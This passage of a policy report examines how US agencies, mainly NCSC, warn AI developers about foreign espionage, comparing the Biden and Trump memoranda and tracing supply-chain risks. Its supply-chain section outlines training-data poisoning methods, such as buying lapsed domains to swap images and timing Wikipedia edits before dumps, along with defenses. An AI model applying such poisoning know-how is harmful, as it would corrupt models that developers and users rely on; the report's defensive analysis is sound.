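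The 2023 bulletin on Chinese law matters more to suppliers with offices in China than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models there. China's revised counter-espionage law took effect the day after the center published the bulletin. The law extended the definition of espionage from state secrets to any documents or data related to national security, without saying what that covered. Mirriam-Grace MacIntyre, then the center's acting deputy director, told The Cipher Brief in 2023 that Chinese authorities could treat a foreign firm's ordinary research on a business partner as spying.

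Young AI companies probably get the most from the advice on investors. A startup has to reveal something to raise money, and a venture capitalist can ask detailed questions about its data and technology without ever investing. MacIntyre described this problem in the same interview and urged startups to identify their "crown jewels" before pitching. An AI company might, for instance, show investors its test results and costs but not its training code.

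The July 2024 bulletin similarly warned startups that foreign adversaries use investments to gain access to sensitive data, according to ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP*. Michael Casey, then the center's director, had given more detail in a speech that January, published as *Remarks As Prepared For Delivery* (2024). He said some investors in American startups go to great lengths to hide their ties to hostile governments by working through companies in third countries. Even a minority stake can bring influence or access.

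Three months after the bulletin, the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) launched *Secure Innovation*, a campaign of shared security advice for tech startups. The launch came a year after an unprecedented summit of their domestic security chiefs, according to NCSC's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups*. The American set includes a quick-start guide for companies, worked scenarios, and advice on foreign travel and on checking business partners. There are separate guides for investors.

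British officials had produced an earlier version in consultation with emerging technology companies and meant it to be affordable for startups, Counter Terror Business reported. They also asked investors to consider who else owned part of a company, since a high-risk shareholder can make it harder to raise money or sell the business later. Founders may find this commercial reason to be careful more persuasive than an appeal to national security. Computer Weekly cited Smiths, a company that lost work with Western militaries because of its links to China and became insolvent in early 2020.

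Casey's speech described tactics like those of the false consultant in the Singapore case. Foreign services pose online as headhunters and flatter their targets, Casey said, then offer paid consulting or ask for a "white paper". They ask for nonpublic information later. They may also pay for a promising target to travel abroad, where they can compromise and pressure them. Yet when NCSC, the FBI and DCSA issued guidance on online recruitment in April 2025, they wrote it for people with federal backgrounds who might be looking for work, according to the American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance on navigating deceptive online recruitment*. That group includes the former intelligence officers whom AI developers have hired, but not the engineers those officers protect, although the same tactics work on them.

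The April 2026 bulletin is harder for an AI developer to use because it defines non-traditional collectors so broadly. NCSC (2026) defined one as someone who has no direct relationship with a foreign intelligence service but acquires technology that supports a foreign government's goals. Such people may not realize what they are doing, and some are US citizens. China and Iran may also pressure their citizens abroad to report on their research. Leading AI developers employ many researchers from abroad, and this definition could put almost any of them under suspicion.

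One of the bulletin's case studies is more practical because it involves large file transfers, which a security team can look for without considering anyone's nationality. An engineer at a company developing military technology copied thousands of files to personal devices. He had also applied to Chinese talent programs with proposals to help China develop technology with military uses. He pleaded guilty in 2025.

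### A closer look at the pitch competition bulletin

In September 2025, NCSC warned about pitch competitions that organizations affiliated with the Chinese government have run in American and Canadian cities for several years. Startups at these contests present their ideas to judges in the hope of winning money or investment. NCSC issued the warning with the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and ODNI's office for economic security (ODNI, *U.S. and Canadian Intelligence Partners Issue Guidance to Protect Western Tech Startups*, 2025). The agencies concluded that the contests exist mainly to attract foreign technology and talent to China.

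NCSC and its partners warned that some organizers of pitch contests ask for details of patents, finances and marketing plans, along with personal data and photographs. The final prize may depend on forming a business in China. In 2024 a Chinese city government held contests in several Western countries and accepted only pitches that matched seven technologies in its industrial policies. It pressed the winners to set up a company in the city and to provide banking and passport details before they could collect their awards.

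The agencies advised startups to find out who runs and pays for a contest, and to check the rules for how the organizers will use their data. Before presenting, a startup should consider patents and nondisclosure agreements and decide what it will not tell the judges. It should also keep a record of every contact. Afterward, it should watch for copies of its product and unusual foreign interest. Anyone who suspects a foreign approach can call the local FBI office. The bulletin also lists separate contacts for reporting worrying investments to AFOSI and the Treasury.

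A leading AI developer is unlikely to enter a contest for startups, but its security chief can still use the names the agencies provided. The agencies identified the China Association for Science and Technology as a key player in many of these events. Since 2016 it has held an annual contest, the China Overseas Talent Innovation and Entrepreneurship Competition, which has received more than 7,400 pitches. The security chief can ask whether any startup the company plans to buy, or to give access to its network, has taken part. If an engineer with a side project wants to attend a final in China, the security chief can explain what the organizers may ask for. Much of this information was already public, but a security chief would have needed a reason to search for it.

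She would have to use the names carefully. Most people enter a contest because they need money, and entering one is not evidence of espionage.

The advice on patents is a poor fit for AI developers. Patent offices normally publish applications, so a company that relies on keeping a training method secret would reveal it by applying. Leaving the method out of the pitch would be safer. The agencies' examples included semiconductors and biomedicine but not AI, although AFOSI described AI as especially at risk when it announced the bulletin.

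By the standard of the five questions, the warning was fairly specific but late. The association's contest was already nine years old. The main American example was an online competition in Atlanta in 2023, whose host had written on a Chinese website that the contest would "attract overseas talent" to China. The organizers boasted of collecting nearly 200 projects from the 2024 competition in Atlanta, a year before the agencies published anything. It is not publicly known whether any startup avoided later contests because of the bulletin.

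### Briefings and their audiences

There is much less evidence about what NCSC tells companies in person. Orlando said in 2021 that the center held regular briefings for industry and universities, but would not name the companies. When The Cipher Brief asked MacIntyre how often the center spoke to companies individually or in small groups, she replied that it engaged with industry associations and private firms and regularly shared threat information. Neither official gave a number, and NCSC has not published a count of its briefings or a list of attendees, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has ever received one.

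One well-documented talk had little to do with AI developers. On January 30, 2024, Casey addressed the Economic Development Association of Alabama in Montgomery. He discussed the state's aerospace, car and bioscience industries and its plans to produce graphite for batteries. He mentioned AI as a tool that China might use to combine the personal data it had stolen and to improve its hacking. He advised technology companies with doubts about an investor to contact their local FBI office. The speech suited an audience whose job was to bring foreign investment to Alabama, and it showed how many industries the small center was trying to cover.

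Casey acknowledged the problem of size that October, at an online event that CSIS's *Counterintelligence 2.0* had advertised as covering how private industry could protect itself. According to Federal News Network's *NCSC seeks to expand counterintelligence outreach*, he said the center was increasingly organizing its outreach around public bulletins and wanted other agencies to give the same message to their own "niche audiences". *Intelligence official highlights coordinating private sector engagement as budget priority* (Livesay, 2024) reported that Casey called this coordination a budget priority. The approach makes sense for an office with few staff, but an AI company may hear NCSC's advice from an FBI agent without knowing where it came from. A survey asking companies whether they had heard from NCSC would then understate its influence.

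By October 2024, the center's insider threat task force had a new team devoted to outreach. One of its officials, Catherine Camilletti, thought more companies were getting in touch for advice, but she gave no figures and did not mention AI companies.

Other organizations share NCSC's documents. The University of Maine (2021) told its researchers about the five-sector fact sheet roughly a month after its release, and the American Hospital Association shared the 2025 recruitment guidance within a day. These reposts show that the warnings reached an organization, but not that anyone acted on them. NCSC also sends material to people who sign up for its mailing list. It has not disclosed how many subscribers it has or whether they include AI developers.

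### Is the advice too general?

A leading AI developer would learn little from most of this guidance. A head of security who spent more than two decades at the FBI already knows that investors can hide their backers and that recruiters can be spies. The UK NCSC, a British cyber agency with the same initials as the American center, describes *Secure Innovation* as support for "early-stage tech businesses". A company defending model weights against a foreign government needs to know which techniques that government's hackers are using and which employees they have approached, and a quick-start guide cannot provide that information.

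The advice is still useful to the rest of the industry. A small AI developer may have no security chief, and its founders may be negotiating with a foreign investor for the first time. Small firms also supply larger ones with data and software, so their mistakes can put a leading developer at risk. Startups can grow quickly, too. Anthropic was less than a year old when NCSC announced its five sectors, and good security habits would have been easier to build then than after it had thousands of employees.

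NCSC's defenders can also argue that its warnings are meant to be broad. The law requires it to issue public warnings, and foreign intelligence services can read anything it publishes. One of its officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the center's "sweet spot" was finding gaps between agencies rather than repeating their work. On this view, companies should expect the FBI to tell them about a suspicious employee and the NSA to tell them about an attack on their network. The clearest public warning to AI developers did come from agencies other than NCSC. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies that had trained their models on the outputs of American models.

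This division of labor explains why NCSC's bulletins do not contain server addresses or suspects' names, but not why they contain so little about AI. The September 2026 advisory shows that a public warning can address the specific problems of AI developers. NCSC has also written for a single industry before. In August 2023 it published a bulletin on the commercial space industry with the FBI and AFOSI, according to a list by NCSC, even though space was not one of the five priority sectors. None of the 14 bulletins has AI in its title. The three case studies in the April 2026 bulletin concern missile detection, aircraft parts and maritime technology, although prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets two years earlier.

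NCSC could write a bulletin for AI developers without revealing anything secret. It could describe how fake recruiters approach AI engineers, which questions about training methods should make a founder suspicious, and what a foreign government could do with stolen model weights. Most of the examples would come from court records and the companies' own reports. In September 2026, nearly five years after making AI a priority, NCSC still had no such bulletin on its resources page.

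## The presidential orders of 2024 and 2026

Two presidents have ordered the intelligence agencies to do more for AI developers than publish bulletins. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. Donald Trump cancelled it on June 5, 2026, and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Such memoranda are written instructions from a president to government agencies. They cannot oblige a company to do anything, and a later president can withdraw them unilaterally.

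### What Biden ordered

Biden's instructions on foreign spies take up a few paragraphs in section 3.2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which also covers model testing and the government's own use of AI. According to the memorandum, foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own national security. US intelligence analysts normally reserve "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%. Section 3.2 lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking as methods that competitors have used before. All but the hacking can begin with something legal, such as funding a laboratory or taking a job, so a company's network defenses may never detect them.

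Biden's 2024 order made it government policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and civil society groups from foreign espionage and to give them "appropriate" assistance where necessary, though the specific tasks it assigned were narrower. Section 3.2 contains no test of when help is necessary and no example of appropriate assistance, so an agency could comply while doing very little.

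| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Review the government's intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff and ODNI | 90 days: January 22, 2025 |
| Find weak points in the AI supply chain | ODNI, with several departments | 180 days: April 22, 2025, then continuously |
| Consider access to AI secrets when reviewing foreign investments | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | No deadline |

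Both deadlines fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Biden's officials had 88 of the 90 days allowed for the priorities review, so they could have finished it before they left.

The President's Intelligence Priorities set out what a president most wants to know, and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework turns those priorities into guidance for the agencies. The guidance affects what the NSA collects and what its analysts read first. If foreign spying on AI companies ranked higher, an analyst would be more likely to notice a message like the one in the Singapore case.

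Section 3.2 required Council staff and ODNI to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries such as chipmaking. No one had to adopt the recommendations, and the section has no specific instruction to tell companies about the threats the agencies find.

### Technology acquired without theft

Biden's officials also worried about "gray-zone" methods of acquiring technology, which *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described as tactics that trigger no clear legal response. In the memorandum's two examples, a foreign government requires an American company to hand technology to a local partner before it can do business in the country, or to keep its data on servers there, where the authorities can reach it more easily.

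The officials were particularly concerned about "critical technical artifacts", meaning information, such as model weights, that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model's abilities.

The only body given a task under this heading was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. It was to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to private knowledge of training techniques, algorithms, hardware advances or critical technical artifacts.

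That is a sensible question to ask about an investor, but it does little to address the two examples. The committee reviews investments in American businesses, so it would miss both a foreign law on where to store data and the venture capitalists in NCSC's warnings who ask questions but never invest.

### A larger promise in the fact sheet

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary issued to the press on the same day, went well beyond section 3.2. It said that the memorandum made collection on competitors' operations against the American AI industry "a top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give AI developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information".

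Section 3.2 contains neither statement, only a review of priorities with no outcome fixed in advance and a general policy of assistance. Yet Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) attributed both statements to the memorandum. A security chief who read only the news could reasonably have expected the government to start contacting the company.

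Biden could have put an order to warn companies in NSM-25's classified annex, which covered sensitive matters. Such an order would have bound the agencies, but companies without access to the annex could not have complained if the agencies ignored it.

Loose drafting seems at least as likely. The fact sheet overstates another provision by describing the AI Safety Institute, then a small office in the Commerce Department, as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Biden's memorandum gave the institute that role only for voluntary testing of AI models. A developer that took the fact sheet literally might have reported a suspected spy to the institute.

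### What the agencies delivered

The results of the priorities review do not appear to be public, which is normal because the government keeps its detailed intelligence priorities secret. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for more than 16 months under Trump, but in that time neither ODNI nor the White House appears to have announced a program for sending developers the information promised in the fact sheet.

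Former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026 saw little progress. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the counterintelligence effort had lagged far behind the threat, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He blamed the shift to counterterrorism after September 11, 2001, which drew away people who had been tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models.

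These witnesses no longer work in government, so they may not know what the agencies have done in secret. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was better placed than the others to know what happened to NSM-25 in its first months. In the testimony that Defense One reported, he discussed the widening range of targets and criticized chip exports to China, but did not mention the 2024 review.

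### Trump's replacement

Trump rescinded NSM-25 in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* says that Biden's memorandum was outdated, burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. None of these complaints concerns foreign espionage, but the rescission also removed section 3.2 of NSM-25.

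Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change between the two memoranda on AI policy for the national security agencies. His assessment appears alongside one by Nguyen in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. The approach to protecting AI developers did change, however. Biden mainly told agencies to study the threat, while Trump told them to work with companies.

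Section 4(c) gives that job to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who works through the agency's AI Security Center. They had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. Trump named six kinds of help that the partnerships may include:

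- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centers
- technical support like that which defense contractors receive

The agencies must build partnerships, but they can choose what those partnerships involve. An agency could comply by running a joint exercise, without ever sharing secret information. Trump also set no standard for how quickly agencies should send warnings or how detailed the warnings should be.

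However, a direct relationship could allow the NSA, which collected the secret, to warn the company without going through the FBI. NSA staff could answer the company's follow-up questions themselves, but they would still have to decide how much they could reveal.

### The missing agencies

Section 4(c) assigns no role to the FBI, although it is the agency a company is most likely to know. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggested otherwise in its summary, which described the FBI and ODNI building "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Those words come from section 2(a) of the memorandum, where the purpose is to make advanced models available to national security staff. Closer contact of that kind might also help with counterintelligence.

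Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the FBI director, among others, and agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so the bureau can take part. But a partnership designed by the military, the Energy Department and the NSA will probably protect companies better against hacking than against spies who approach employees in person. The word "counterintelligence" does not appear in the public text.

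Section 4(c) also omits the Department of Homeland Security. The lawsuit protection in the 2015 information-sharing law depends on sharing through that department, so a developer that sent details of an attack straight to the NSA might lose it.

In section 4(e), Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, whereas Biden's review had been about foreign spying on American AI. The two subjects overlap, because a Chinese model that behaves like an American one may be evidence of copying. But an analyst who studies what Chinese laboratories have built could easily miss a recruiter writing to an engineer in California. Trump also asked the State Department for a strategy to share the findings with allies, but he gave no similar instruction for sharing them with companies.

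### Help with vetting staff

Vetting is the part of section 4(c) that deals most directly with human spies, but Trump did not explain how it should work. In the simplest version, agency staff could teach company recruiters how false applicants invent a work history. In a more ambitious version, companies could submit applicants' names to be checked against government records.

Such a check could help against the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic mentioned in its stock market filing. Government records that employers cannot see might show that a passport number was fake or that an address had turned up in an earlier investigation. The check would be much less useful against the man in Singapore, because the engineer in that case is who she claims to be, has worked at the company for some time and would have passed any check when it hired her.

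It is harder to say what the company would hear back. An unexplained recommendation not to hire someone would be like the vaguest tearline, which the company could only trust or ignore. The applicant might never learn of the check. NSPM-11 creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a rejected applicant could not use it to demand an explanation.

People who grew up abroad would probably be at the greatest disadvantage. The government may have few records on them, and a cautious employer could treat that as a warning sign, even though federal law forbids rejecting applicants because of their national origin. This matters more for AI than for most industries. In NSM-25, Biden called it a national security priority to bring skilled foreigners into American AI, with appropriate vetting. Trump's offer of help is not limited to foreigners, so it could also cover employees who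 are American citizens.

A workable version would probably be small. Companies could ask for checks only on people about to get access to model weights or unreleased training methods, tell them beforehand, and let them correct mistakes. Section 4(c) neither prohibits nor requires this.

### Which companies are willing

Any large developer may hesitate to let intelligence agencies near its staff files, but Anthropic has a particular reason. One of the four officials who are now supposed to protect it is the Secretary of War, whose department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits in its Pentagon contract, which barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, recounted in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz that the Pentagon made the designation in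 response.

Nguyen considered the partnerships part of a larger bargain in which the government offers contracts, threat intelligence and help against distillation, and in return wants assurance that no company can switch off or alter a system the military depends on. Trump told agencies in section 3(b) of the memorandum to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

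He left agencies a way to keep warning such a company. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. Section 4(c) also doesn't require a company to have a contract to receive help. Under these rules, a developer could lose its government business and keep receiving warnings, but its managers might not want to discuss their weakest defenses with a department that had just dismissed them.

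On June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes that access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those conditions are necessary because every official who can use an unreleased model is another person a foreign service could try to recruit. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

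### The October deadline

No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) by October 3 or in the two months after.

*China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on Chinese distillation in early September, calling the activity "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Distillation is the only threat Trump named in section 4(c), so the advisory fits his purpose. But the advisory was public, so companies did not have to be partners to read it. Two of the three agencies that issued it have no assigned role in the partnerships.

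On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Good internal controls can detect theft, but the companies carry out these measures themselves, whereas Section 4(c) covers what the government should do for them.

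Two days later, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was still urging deeper collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*), with the deadline two days away.

On October 4, the day after it passed, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and others. According to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), the force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, among others, and CISA has no visible part in it. Trump did not specify its powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The force could become the office that runs the partnerships, for which Clayton is already responsible as Director of National Intelligence, but the announcement included no list of partner companies.

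The agencies may have met the deadline without announcing it. A company that has just agreed to let the NSA examine its defenses has good reason not to publicize it, and Trump asked for neither a public announcement nor a report. By contrast, section 5(e) gave officials the same 120 days to write a strategy for securing the government's own AI systems and required them to submit it to the White House for review before publication, so someone there would notice if it never arrived.

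### The two orders compared

| | NSM-25, section 3.2 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | ODNI with National Security Council staff; the foreign investment committee for its own reviews | Departments of War and Energy, ODNI and the NSA, with no single leader |
| Mandatory for agencies | Reviewing priorities, finding supply-chain weaknesses | Developing partnerships |
| Left to agencies | When and how to help companies | Which of the six kinds of help to offer |
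| Left to companies | Whether to accept help | Whether to take part at all |
| NCSC | Not named | Not named |
| Evidence outsiders could check | Almost none, because the priorities are secret | Only what agencies or companies choose to disclose |

Neither order names NCSC, which is striking because Congress gave it the duty of warning the private sector. The Director of National Intelligence could assign it ODNI's share of the partnerships, and its lists of industry contacts would be useful, but neither president required this. For a developer looking for someone to call, section 4(c) lists four senior officials and one NSA center.

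Trump's 2026 order is better for a company under attack because it at least puts government specialists in contact with the people who guard the model weights. Biden's 2024 order was more explicit about foreign intelligence services, and its priorities review might have produced more warnings to pass on to companies. An administration could have kept both the priorities review and the contact with specialists.

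Congress could make the partnerships permanent. Nguyen urged lawmakers to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation, although his examples were rules on weapons, surveillance and testing, and funding for staff and computing, rather than the partnerships. Without a law, a later memorandum focused on other issues could drop section 4(c), as happened with section 3.2.

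### Why quantum research has its own team

On June 22, 2026, seventeen days after signing NSPM-11, Trump signed two orders on quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing and sensing. One of them, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), expands the Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team, which still has no equivalent for AI developers.

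The FBI was instructed to expand the team, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Several law enforcement and intelligence agencies will work through it, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). The team's job is to protect university and industrial research from foreign espionage (Quantum Computing Report, 2026) and to study the threats to that research (Nextgov, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, 2026).

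Defense One noted in its report on the July hearing that the White House had told agencies to help safeguard AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum. That still appears to be true in early December. The September accord covers the companies' own practices, and the October task force has a much broader purpose. IANS reported on December 2 that the administration has also disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. A classified annex to NSPM-11, due by September 3, might provide for an AI team, but no official has publicly mentioned such a team.

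One reason to treat the two fields differently is that quantum computing is a much smaller industry, so one team can plausibly know most of the important laboratories. AI developers depend on chipmakers, cloud companies and data centers, whose problems several agencies handle. A dedicated team also does not guarantee good warnings. The quantum team's results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers it has warned or whether it has stopped a theft.

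An AI version of the FBI's quantum team would still fill the main gap in section 4(c), because it would put the FBI in charge of the human side of the threat and give a thirty-person company one team to call. Creating it might not require another presidential order, since the quantum team already existed when Trump told the FBI to expand it.

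## The search for weak points in the AI supply chain

An AI developer that secures its own offices and networks can still have its model stolen through a supplier's mistake. In his 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, Biden therefore told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to find the weak points in the AI supply chain, meaning everything needed to build and run a model.

### The critical-nodes list

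Under the White House memorandum, ODNI first had to identify the "critical nodes" of the supply chain. The memorandum does not define the term, but a node is presumably critical if developers cannot easily replace it, as with a factory that makes chips nobody else can make. ODNI then had to list the "most plausible avenues" by which foreign actors could disrupt or compromise these nodes.

The Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were to help, along with other intelligence agencies where appropriate. The list was due on April 22, 2025, and ODNI was to keep working on it after that. The same agencies had to take "all steps, as appropriate" to reduce the risks, but Biden gave them no new powers for this.

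No version of the list appears to be public. ODNI may have finished it and kept it secret, since a foreign service could use a guide to where American AI is easiest to damage. But the government can publish some of this kind of analysis. The White House's *2021-2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* (December 2024) included public chapters on semiconductors and information technology. A similar document on AI could have named the critical nodes without describing how to attack them.

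Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which ended ODNI's duty under NSM-25 to maintain the list. Any existing list would still be in the agencies' files. The new memorandum defines the "AI technology stack" broadly, from chips, servers and cloud services to data labeling and finished applications. The public White House text directs ODNI to study the foreign stack but assigns nobody to search the American one for weak points.

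Two other duties cover part of the gap. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is still legally required to survey the private sector's vulnerabilities, though it long neglected that work. Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order (Federal Register, 2025) also required ODNI and the Defense and Homeland Security departments to include flaws in AI software in their existing systems for tracking vulnerabilities.

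### One model, traced back

Suppose an American developer rents machines from a cloud company to train a model, then sells access to the model through the same company. The table traces the model back through its suppliers. No published order assigns the warnings for each link in this chain to a particular agency, so the last column is an inference from what each agency normally does.

| Link | Main threat | Who would probably warn whom |
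|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Theft of model weights | FBI or NSA to the cloud company, which tells the developer |
| Data center | Cutoff of power, sabotage | FBI or CISA to the operator and its electric utility |
| Servers | Tampering with parts or built-in software | CISA to everyone who uses the equipment |
| Chips | Cutoff of supply, theft of designs | FBI to an American designer; Taiwan's authorities to a factory there |
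| Chipmaking equipment | Theft of technology | FBI to an American maker; an allied service to a foreign one |
| Training data | Tampering | NSA, CISA and FBI to the public |
| Open-source software | Tampering | CISA to the public |

The cloud company stores the weights, so its errors can expose them. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed first and told Microsoft, because it paid for more detailed activity logs than many customers had. AI developers have good reason to ask for these logs too.

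An attack on a data center's electricity supply can also shut it down. In November 2023 the FBI telephoned the small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to warn that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese government hacking group, had probably entered its network. The warning was specific enough for the utility to act on, but the hackers had been in the network since about February. American agencies believe the group wants to be able to cut off essential services in a crisis.

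Tampering with servers is harder to document. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for the server company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Flaws in a server's built-in software are a better-established danger. In June 2025 CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the software that administrators use to control servers remotely.

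The chips themselves probably come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In August 2018 a virus accidentally spread through its factories after staff installed software on a new machine, disrupting production for about three days. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop deliveries for much longer, and an early warning would help only developers that could still buy chips elsewhere. Smugglers can also divert finished chips to China, which is a matter for export controls.

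TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken technical data. Such a theft doesn't immediately harm American AI developers, but it could help China make chips for their rivals. American agencies would normally have to go through the Dutch authorities, and get their approval, to warn ASML.

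### Poisoned data and borrowed code

American agencies have given more detailed advice on training data than on any other part of the AI supply chain. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide written with CISA, the FBI and three allied agencies, explains how an outsider could "poison" data by altering it so that a model trained on it misbehaves.

Some large image collections are lists of captions and web addresses, and the pictures stay on other people's websites. When an owner lets a site's domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The list stays the same, but the next developer to download the collection gets the new pictures. Buying enough domain names to poison one such collection, COYO-700M, could cost as little as $60. The collection's curators can defend against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that developers can discard any download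 that does not match.

Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages for download twice a month, at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a page is copied, when volunteers may not have time to remove it. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Copying the pages in random order or holding back new edits for review would make the timing harder to exploit.

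These figures come from research published in 2023, which showed what attackers could do, not that a foreign government has done it. The fixes also don't cover pages that developers gather from the open web, where there is no trusted original to compare. NSA suggests relying on agreement among websites for those pages, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. That makes poisoning more expensive, but it would also discard accurate material that appears only once.

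There are more public cases involving software. In 2024 someone tampered with a published AI library, a package of ready-made code, so that it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of a guide that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026. A foreign intelligence service could use the same method to look for model weights. The guide also warns that people keep uploading AI models with malicious code in their files to popular sharing sites, where security checks can miss it. Loading such a file can run the code, so a developer that downloads a rival's free model to study it should insist on a format that contains only the weights.

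Government agencies may not be the first to find such tampering. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins discovered a hidden entry point in XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many Linux systems. Someone using a false name had spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. CISA published an alert the same day the engineer went public, but its quick response depended on one person's decision to look into the slow logins.

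### The center's program and the purchasing council

NCSC has run a supply-chain program for years. In 2018 it began promoting April as National Supply Chain Integrity Month, when it and other agencies publish advice. It has urged companies to avoid depending on a single source, check their suppliers' security and identify what they most need to protect. An AI developer can follow the last two suggestions but cannot fully follow the first, because ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced AI chips.

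The center also helps decide what the government buys through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress created in 2018 to judge whether a supplier endangers the government. An official of the White House budget office chairs the council. Its members include ODNI (the law specifically names NCSC) and the departments that contain the FBI, NSA and CISA.

*First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that a case can begin with a referral from inside or outside the government. An AI developer could therefore report a suspicious supplier. The Federal Acquisition Security Council's final rule (2021) describes how it shares information about risks and recommends orders. The council must tell the supplier about a recommendation and give the supplier a chance to object. The Director of National Intelligence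 then decides whether to issue an order for the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, and the Secretary of Defense for the military. An order can forbid agencies to buy a product, require them to remove it, or both.

The first public order came almost seven years after the law. In September 2025 ODNI announced that it had excluded Acronis, which sells backup and security software, from purchases by intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the public entry, which gives July 11 as the date the order took effect. The reasons are in a notice sent to Acronis, so two months after the order took effect, a developer that backed up its files with Acronis would have learned that the company worried ODNI, but not whether to check its backups for theft or just change suppliers.

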